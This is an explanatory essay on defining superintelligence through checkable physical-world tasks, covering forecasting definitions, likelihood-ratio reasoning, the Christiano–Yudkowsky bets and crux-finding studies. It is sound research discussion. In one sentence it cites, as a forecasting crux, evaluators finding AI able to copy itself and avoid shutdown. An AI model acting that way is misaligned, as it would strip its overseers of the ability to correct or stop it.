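# Defining superintelligence by physical-world tasks: uses in forecasting and debate

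## Why forecasters replace "superintelligence" with concrete tasks

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans, or the best human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers usually place it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, and they call the transition from AGI to superintelligence the takeoff. People have long argued about how fast a takeoff would go and what it would do to the physical world. Some forecasters and debaters now replace the word "superintelligence" with a task a machine would have to do, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to the cell, running a laboratory, keeping an industrial economy going without people, or surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. They call this operationalization, which means replacing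 a vague term with an outcome that observers could check.

Forecasters use concrete tasks because people can mean different things by the same abstract term, as the debate over "fast" and "slow" takeoffs shows. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. When the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff" in 2018, he meant a few years, and at least one reader replied that he had always called that fast. The two could have disagreed about the word while expecting much the same future. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote a dated, quantitative scenario because claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague".

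### Three definitions

Bostrom's book also contains the most quoted definition of superintelligence: an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) repeats it almost word for word. The definition works well enough in a philosophy book, but its terms are too vague for a bet. It doesn't specify how much better "greatly" means. "Humans" might mean the best single person in each field or the whole field working together, which are very different standards. And because "virtually all" allows an unspecified number of exceptions, two people can agree that a system failed at a task and still disagree about whether the failure disqualifies it.

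*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Its benchmark is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The paper fixes the technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it. But nobody will shut a research field away for a decade with old computers, so a judge would have to guess how the humans would have done. That is awkward for a subject that *What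 comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

Forecasters favour the term "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to forecasting work by Ryan Greenblatt in 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than DeepMind's, because the AI only has to match individual experts, not beat an organised group of them. Genewein and colleagues themselves place a broadly expert-level system between AGI and ASI.

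The wording of even this definition varies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same forecasting group's November 2026 update, describes TED-AI once as AI that can automate all white-collar work and once as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The April definition used "at least as good" instead of "better" and covered only "cognitive" tasks. The group presumably still means what it meant in April, but white-collar work includes some physical tasks, such as walking round building sites, and "virtually all tasks", read literally, includes manual trades such as plumbing.

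"Cognitive" is the most important word for physical tasks, but it has no clear boundary. Choosing the next experiment is clearly cognitive, unlike lifting a crate. But a lot of skilled work is hard to classify, such as noticing by feel that a valve is about to stick.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguous terms explain some of the disagreement over AGI forecasts but leave a substantial part unexplained, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Using a concrete task can remove the disagreement over terms and show how much remains.

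### The parts of a checkable task

A task that can settle a forecast needs a stated outcome, limits on resources and time, a rule about human help, and a judge. Most early proposals have only some of these. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper that sorts AI systems into "levels of AGI", reviews several. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. This fixes the outcome, the starting capital and, roughly, the time, but not whether a person may sign the contracts. The "Coffee Test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's variant of it, which requires working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, specify little beyond an outcome.

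People who propose these tasks most often forget to specify who will judge the result. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone grade an AI on their tests and publish a score, and leave readers to decide whether the grader was reasonable. This is sensible for a research framework, but a forecasting platform such as Metaculus has to produce one answer, so it relies on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened.

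Marcus's kitchen task can be used to test a small part of the claim that superintelligence will soon master the physical world. The numbers below are arbitrary and only for illustration.

1. **Outcome.** A robot under AI control will cook dinner in a kitchen it has never been in. One lucky dinner would satisfy that, so: dinner for four, from a recipe handed over at the door, in at least 18 of 20 private homes.
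2. **Resources.** One robot of a model on public sale, with the utensils and ingredients already in the house. Without this line a developer could bring a purpose-built kitchen.
3. **Time.** Two hours for each dinner, and the whole trial finished by 31 December 2029. The two limits do different work: the first belongs to the task and the second to the forecast.
4. **Human help.** Nobody steers the robot, advises it or touches the food. If someone presses the emergency stop, that dinner counts as a failure.
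5. **Judge.** Three professional cooks, chosen by neither the developer nor anyone with money on the result, taste and vote. If nobody has run the trial by the deadline, the answer is "no".

A forecaster could predict that by 31 December 2029, a robot on public sale, controlled by AI and without human help, will cook dinner for four in at least 18 of 20 unfamiliar homes. To count, a dinner must be ready within two hours and three independent cooks must find it acceptable. Two people who disagree about much else could agree on whether the prediction had come true.

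Their agreement would narrow the claim, though, from mastery of the physical world to cooking dinners. Morris and colleagues raise a similar problem with Marcus's list of tasks. They say that failing some of the tasks may indicate that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is one. The rule about missing trials also makes a "no" ambiguous, since it might mean that the robot could not cook or that no insurer would cover the attempt.

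### The views the tasks are meant to test

On the fastest view, AI systems take over AI research, each generation speeds up the development of the next (an intelligence explosion), and new physical technology follows within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues described this view in April 2025 and predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, space colonisation begins around 2030 in their scenario. Their own median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's. The idea of an intelligence explosion gained support in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds,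 a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano, who advocated the "slow takeoff" view in 2018, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A person can accept these claims about AI without expecting new factories and other physical technology to follow within a few years.

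Others accept the intelligence explosion but expect physical change to come more slowly, because experiments take time and factories and power stations have to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, hold a moderate form of this view. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, overall research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate, which they think is enough for a century of technological progress in under ten years. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in fields such as particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They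 still foresee an industrial explosion, a rapid growth of production once machines build the machines, so they expect physical constraints to slow progress only partly. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of the slowdown as an open question, because AI adds research effort but each further advance tends to require more of it, and small differences between those two rates decide the outcome. They also warn that an AI far above human level would not necessarily be able to build a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) or rearrange matter at will.

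On a more gradual view, AI changes the world through the ordinary economy. Systems improve year by year, firms reorganise around them, and growth picks up without any one system or date marking the break. Christiano held a fast version of this view in 2018, and the economist Robin Hanson has long defended a slower one that extrapolates from historical trends. A large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, also lends this view some support. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a single definition can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years, much less than the 69-year gap between these medians, so many respondents do seem to expect a long delay between ability and use. But the answers date from 2023 and are weak evidence of what the same people would say after the advances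 of 2026.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" that spreads over decades. Genewein and colleagues summarise the position as saying that AGI might have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and at a pace to which societies can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from gradualists about the outcome as well as the speed, since they expect one more general-purpose tool rather than an economy transformed by degrees. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such sceptics and those they call "transformationalists" disagree mainly about how technology changes history, and only secondarily about AI. If they are right, a laboratory demonstration will persuade few sceptics, who may accept that an AI has the ability but ask what difference it has made.

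### Why definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks

The main definitions of AGI deliberately exclude physical tasks, although a test of these views would seem to need them. Morris and colleagues hold as a principle that AGI should be defined by cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, and that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required. They observe that physical capabilities seem to lag behind cognitive ones. A definition that required a robot body would therefore exclude a system that already outperformed people at everything done on a computer. They allow that a system might need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world, in which case robotics would matter as a means of learning.

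Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason. They want to measure what a mind can do, and regard motor skill and touch as matters of "actuators or sensors". Their framework divides human cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%. The tests closest to manual skill require the AI to work out from a picture which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, and to draw circles with a mouse. An AI could score 100% without ever moving an object. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

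Leaving out physical tasks is reasonable when measuring minds, and other writers have done it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt the "Expert" level of Morris and colleagues, defined as performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues put progress in robotics outside the scope of their report, though they note that the scale and form of AI's interfaces with the world "will also matter greatly". A long-running Metaculus question on the first general AI system is an exception, since it combines cognitive tests with robotic ones. In February 2025 its forecasters expected such a system in mid-2030.

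The exclusion hides where the two explosive views disagree. Someone who expects new physical technology within a couple of years of superintelligence and someone who expects a long wait for laboratories and power stations can agree on the date of every cognitive milestone. To distinguish the two views, forecasters need to ask about a physical outcome to which they assign clearly different probabilities.

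Morris and colleagues also remove part of the dispute by defining AGI by potential rather than deployment, so a system qualifies once it has shown it can do the work, whether or not anyone uses it. They reason that laws, social attitudes and safety concerns can all delay the use of a capable system. Gradualists and those who see AI as a normal technology, however, consider those delays a large part of the subject. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three events that forecasts often conflate: a capability exists somewhere, organisations use it, and society measurably changes.

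### The forecasts of November 2026

The best-known current forecasts concern the first of those events. In the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026, all the authors said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This was an abrupt change from August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' dates had barely moved. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

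The METR report was the largest single cause. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's own model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. The group then ran several extrapolations, which gave central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The forecast therefore draws on more than one method, but much of it depends on one investigation of one company and on a guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, if not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting.

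The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone also shows a different way to define a capability precisely. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This choice combines quality, speed and cost in one judgement, but no company will face exactly that choice, so the judge must estimate which option it would prefer. Neither this milestone nor TED-AI, both from the AI Futures Project, requires anyone to have built anything physical, so both could be reached on schedule without any change in the world's factories. Mowshowitz lists six different things that people mean by AI "timelines", and separates the date a system with particular capabilities arrives from the date it first affects the physical world.

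## When a task separates rival views and when it hides an assumption

Forecasters can use a likelihood ratio to measure how well a physical task separates rival views of takeoff. The ratio is the probability of a result if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Suppose a certain kind of factory has a 60% chance of existing by 2030 if a fast view is right and a 20% chance if a slow view is right. If the factory appears by then, the odds on the fast view triple. If it doesn't, they halve, because the chance of no factory was 40% under the fast view and 80% under the slow view. Even an impressive result has a ratio of one, and favours neither view, if it is equally likely under both.

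### Expected information

People have to choose a task before they know how it will turn out, so a large likelihood ratio for success isn't enough reason to choose one. They also need to consider how likely success is and what they would learn from failure. Expected information combines these. It is the average reduction in a person's uncertainty across the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

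The unit is the bit. Someone who gives one view probability p, and gives its only rival the rest, has an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is one bit at even odds and zero at certainty. The expected information from a task is H before the result minus the average H after it.

The following numbers are invented. A forecaster starts at even odds between a fast view and a slow one, and compares two tasks that a machine might complete by 2030.

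| | Extreme feat | Intermediate feat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the fast view | 10% | 70% |
| Probability on the slow view | 0.01% | 20% |
| Forecaster's overall chance of success | 5% | 45% |
| Belief in the fast view after success | 99.9% | 78% |
| Belief in the fast view after failure | 47% | 27% |
| Expected information | 0.05 bits | 0.19 bits |

Success at the extreme feat would be nearly decisive. Its likelihood ratio is 1,000, and it would remove 0.99 of the forecaster's one bit of uncertainty. But the forecaster has only a 5% chance of seeing it. Failure would barely change the forecaster's beliefs, because it is 90% likely even on the fast view. The intermediate feat can't decide between the views, but the forecaster learns something from either result, because success is likely on the fast view and failure is likely on the slow view.

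An extreme task can still be a useful test. If the extreme feat had a 90% chance by 2030 on the fast view, instead of 10%, the expected information would rise to about 0.76 bits, because failure would then count heavily against that view. The task becomes a poor test when people cite it as an example of what superintelligence could do but give it little chance of happening by any particular date.

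### Agreement that hides a disagreement

A task can also fail as a test because a single probability combines several beliefs. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, are asked whether AI will run a certain industrial process by 2030. Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to do the work, but only a 20% chance that it will be deployed in time if it can. Ben puts those chances at 30% and 60%, so both forecast 18% even though they disagree about each step.

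Anna and Ben agree only because their different estimates happen to multiply to the same number. If a laboratory demonstrated tomorrow that AI could do the work, Anna would raise her forecast to 20% and Ben would raise his to 60%. If 2030 passed and no AI was running the process, Anna would still be 88% sure that AI had been able to do it, while Ben would put the chance at 15%. The question they were asked can't separate their views, because they gave it the same forecast, but a question about the demonstration alone would.

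A physical task usually multiplies more than two factors. If the task is for AI to develop a new battery and get it into production by some date, then:

1. The AI must have the ability to design the battery and plan its manufacture.
2. The battery must be physically feasible with obtainable materials.
3. The experiments must finish in time. Some tests of ageing take months, however clever the designer.
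4. Someone must supply the capital for laboratories, machines and a factory.
5. Regulators, planners, insurers and owners must give permission.
6. Someone must want the result, in the form the task describes, more than the other things the money could buy.

Six factors at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, while six at 80% give 26%, so people who differ slightly on every factor can end up far apart overall. Each probability should be conditional on the factors before it, because treating the factors as independent can make the combined probability too low. A sufficiently capable AI might replace some experiments with simulation, attract investors and prepare the permit applications, which would raise several of the other probabilities at once. Much of the dispute about superintelligence and the physical world is about how large this effect would be.

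*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question, putting in one's own probabilities and calculating the answer. Anna and Ben would quickly find where they disagree if they did this.

### Looking for bets in 2021

The best-documented attempt to find questions that separate rival views was by Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expected a much more abrupt takeoff. In September 2021, they discussed a test that Christiano had proposed three years earlier. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI became powerful enough to bypass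 the human economy.

Although these predictions plainly conflict, the test doesn't cleanly separate the views behind them, because Yudkowsky's forecast rested partly on limits to deployment. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little while the rest of the process remained bureaucratic. An AI might likewise be able to drive cars but unable to get them onto the roads. In a later session he said it was very plausible that a world without Earth's restrictions on migration, housing and medical supply would double its output before AGI hit it hard, though maybe not in four years. If no boom came, the reason could therefore be that AI was weak or that people wouldn't let it do much. He thought the obstacles would matter until an AI could get round them, and then all stop mattering at once.

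The two men also wanted questions that would resolve sooner. According to the transcript of that later session, they spent more than an hour looking for some with Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including language model revenue, benchmark scores, robotics, wages and the size of industries. Yudkowsky kept declining because he had no opinion about the next few years that differed from that of a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). If Christiano said that Moore's law would stay on trend for three years, Yudkowsky would say so too. Cotra objected that a view that eventually departs so far from the trends should depart from them somewhere before 2030.

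Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely competent at a narrow skill to better than any human would keep getting shorter, as it had between chess and Go. But he worried that Christiano would extrapolate from the same data and predict the same thing. In a later discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano each believed his own model followed from the present-day world, so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction about it. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise faster than trend. Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a break in a trend, and he expected benchmark trends to continue because developers aim at the benchmarks.

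Cotra's argument was stronger. Someone who thinks surprises are more common than trend-followers believe should be willing to bet on a large enough set of trends, even without knowing which one will break. But the two sides might expect nearly the same number of surprises over two or three years, in which case we should expect to learn little from the bets.

Physical tasks came up in the same search, but most would be achieved too late to be useful. Christiano said he doubted that, before the four-year doubling, anyone would have prototypes of factories that could build factories in under two years. Yudkowsky expected such factories only long after AI had transformed everything. Neither expected to see one before then, so they would learn nothing if none appeared.

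Yudkowsky nevertheless thought the factory was a useful test. He said that if Tesla were preparing to build a fully self-duplicating factory, including its mining, chips and solar panels, they would clearly be in "the Paulverse and not in the Eliezerverse". He regretted that the test could prove only Christiano right. Success would have an enormous likelihood ratio in favor of Christiano's view, but failure would have a ratio near one for many years.

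Easier versions of the factory task separated Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views even less. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Tesla fully automated a plant that turned refined metals and computer chips into cars, and he expected this to have very little effect on GDP. Christiano expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing, with very modest effects on GDP. He also thought that automated factories would leave out mining for a long time because mining is cheap. A task that requires every step from ore to finished factory therefore tests whether anyone would bother to automate a cheap step, as well as whether machines could do it.

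One of Christiano and Yudkowsky's more promising ideas was to take a firm that had halved the labour in some process, calculate how far its costs should fall, and compare that with the actual fall. Christiano said he would be a bit surprised if costs fell by only half the calculated amount, and more surprised if they didn't fall at all. But he said this before Yudkowsky had given his own figure, and Yudkowsky could then no longer think of one independently. After that, they hid their numbers from each other until both had answered.

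Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to stating a likelihood ratio when they discussed spending. Yudkowsky thought that if spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an observer should start to suspect that Christiano's view was right, and that $10 trillion was perhaps twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Asked what would favor Yudkowsky's view instead, Christiano named a large gap between what AI looked technically able to do and what it actually did. He added that this would need a lot of work to operationalize. The difficulty is that judging such a gap means separating what AI can do from how it is deployed.

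A similar problem arose when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed whether limited AI systems could do science. An obvious test was whether such systems could write papers that reviewers would praise. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of the review system, so his view didn't rule out such papers. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which they made opposing predictions. The proposed test assumed that reviewers can recognise real science, which only Ngo believed. Nate Soares, who was moderating, suggested distilling specific disagreements first and worrying afterwards about whether anyone could bet on them.

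History didn't provide an agreed test either. In a follow-up, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues argued about how much one could infer about AI from the record of other technologies. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, supposed for the sake of argument that one technology in twenty had made a sudden leap in impact. He would then start with a probability of about 5% that AI would do so, and look for specific reasons to change it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the general record almost irrelevant once one knew that the technology was a new kind of general intelligence. He compared Shah's approach to entering a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. More data about steamships and bridges wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because it was about whether such data counted.

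### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

The one clean bet Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year for the best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he identified by a rule based on each problem's position and subject.

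The bet avoided most of the factors listed above, because an exam needs no factory, planning permission or customers. It did include one such obstacle at first, because they modelled it on an existing challenge that required developers to make their AI open-source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

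The stakes were points of credit, calculated from the likelihood ratio. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so it would earn him log₂(16/8), or one bit. No medal was slightly more likely on Christiano's, 92% against 84%, and would earn him about an eighth of a bit. For an observer who trusted the two men equally, the expected information was only about 0.01 bits, a fifth of what the invented extreme feat offers. When Yudkowsky raised the four-year doubling again, Christiano offered a bet on fast growth but guessed that they would get more expected information from disagreements about likelier events. He also saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win a growth bet until just before the end of the world, which made winning unsatisfying.

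Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change implies a likelihood ratio of about two. A silver or bronze would not change either probability.

He also said that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded and economically important areas. His disagreement with Yudkowsky about takeoff was over that question.

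Some commenters on the post saw a further assumption in the medal itself. A human who wins gold usually has broad mathematical ability, but a program could collect many of the points by brute calculation, since algebraic solvers can handle much of the geometry. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder competition, pointed out that in 2015 a specialised program might have scored 35 points out of 42 while being nowhere near able to solve the last problem. Christiano agreed that the gold was noisy, and said that the four attempts had made him raise his probability considerably.

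In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each reported a score of 35 on the International Math Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's statement that three former medallists had graded every proof and agreed on the scores. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. Both companies used general language models rather than the geometry solvers the commenters had in mind. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Both systems missed problem six, the hardest that year under Christiano's rule.

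*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that even this result revealed little about new abilities. The contest happened to contain five easy or medium problems and one exceptionally hard one. Existing systems could already solve problems as difficult as the five, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The main advance was in reliability, since each system had submitted a single answer to each problem and left no logical gaps in the five proofs.

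The bet was still a reasonable one. Relative to what people knew in 2021, a gold medal by 2025 was real evidence of rapid progress. But most of that evidence came before the contest, including a Google system that solved four of the six problems in 2024, so the medal added little. By then the bet's connection to takeoff had also become less clear. One commenter on Christiano's post wrote that they had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

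### Milestones in the 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines* records a three-hour discussion in 2023 between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch. They said how much given events would change their forecasts, rather than betting on an outcome. Their median forecasts for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs were 13, 4 and 40 years away, respectively. They also answered a question about humanity's energy use, but spent most of the time on remote jobs.

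At the end, Kokotajlo wrote a quick six-stage scenario running from early 2024 to late 2026. For each stage, each participant then gave a probability of AGI by 2027, assuming the scenario had come true up to that stage.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A larger model can operate a computer from screenshots | 50% | 28% | 6% |
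| 2. Its developer trains it as a general assistant, and people rave about it | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A still larger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat a newer model as a co-worker, and AI researchers are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does basically all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

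The first four stages would have widened the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities from 44 percentage points to 60. But Kokotajlo's odds would have risen ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's nearly sevenfold, so the three roughly agreed about how strong the evidence would be and differed mainly in their starting probabilities. Events of this kind would have raised all three probabilities without doing much to settle the dispute.

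Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% at stage five, an apparent exception, came partly from the wording. He had taken "basically all the work" to mean that AI was running the laboratory by itself, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. When someone pointed out that the AI might be doing the research while humans managed it, Erdil said that on that reading he would be far below 95%. He had already complained that the stages were ambiguous. Kokotajlo and Erdil had agreed on a number while imagining different events, much as Anna and Ben agree on 18% for different reasons.

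Another, sharper test from the dialogue was whether an AI trained on many platform and puzzle games could become decent at a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen, after the equivalent of an hour's play. Erdil said success would move him substantially towards Cotra's view, because he doubted that AI would soon transfer its skills so far. Success would also have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's view. The test wasn't crucial for Kokotajlo, because he expected AI to speed up its own development without such transfer.

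In later comments on these forecasts, one reader noted in early 2025 that progress had been much faster than in Erdil's median scenario, which had an Olympiad gold after perhaps five years and AI companies earning about $30 billion a year after ten. Cotra had also shortened her timelines, because agents were improving on benchmarks almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had expected AI assistants that could book flights and do simple shopping by then, and there were none she would use. She took this as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo agreed that useful assistants had not arrived but gave this hardly any weight as evidence, because he had predicted that they would arrive only a year or two before superintelligence.

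Kokotajlo explained that the scenario was a thought experiment that ran about a year faster than his median forecast. It put superintelligent AGI in the third quarter of 2026. That date has passed, and the November 2026 forecasts still place even a Superhuman AI Researcher in the future.

### Searching for cruxes systematically

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make this search less dependent on two people's patience. It looks for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. Its larger question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100, so its results bear on takeoff only indirectly, but its methods would work equally well for physical tasks.

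For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change it. Interviewees had to consider each event at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event in the same chain, and these chains form the branches of the tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen.

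The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster should expect their belief to change after learning the answer. They expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible, which is the value of learning the answer to the larger question itself. At even odds that maximum is one bit, so the extreme and intermediate feats above would score about 5% and 19% on a similar scale.

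Real questions scored lower. The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. Another, about revenue from deep learning by 2030, scored 1.7%. The best platform question scored 0.28%, and one about a well-known bet on the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

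The comparison shows that popularity is a poor guide to what would change people's minds. It is weaker evidence about which questions are best, because it relies on quick judgements about very unlikely events by eight people, most of them sceptical about the risk. It also took more than 20 interviews to produce. The Institute has since put the larger question and its four most informative indicators on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast them.

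A question can inform two people without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore added a second measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's beliefs. They call a question a convergent crux if it should narrow the gap and a divergent one if it should widen it. The laboratory demonstration would be divergent for Anna and Ben, who start with no gap and would end up 40 points apart.

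Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The participants read, held video calls and proposed cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median member of the worried group spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though several of them attributed the fall to the public attention that followed the release of GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

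Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the near future didn't explain much of it either. One of the best convergent cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI had certain dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. People often discuss near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, but these were weak cruxes. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

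The groups also agreed about the main cognitive milestone. The median probability that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics explained that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would probably still require people.

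## Making two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky's best-known physical task is "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level," as he words it in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was using the task at least three years before he and Christiano looked for bets, and he didn't mean it as a forecast. In a longer version, which people in later debates quote as the exact text, the AI also has to place the strawberries "onto this particular plate here".

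Nobody can make two identical strawberries. Growers raise genetically identical plants from runners, but the fruits still differ in size, shape and the arrangement of their millions of cells. Yudkowsky told Harris that he chose the task because it is clearly possible under the laws of physics but would force an AI to invent its own sophisticated biotechnology.

### A test of control

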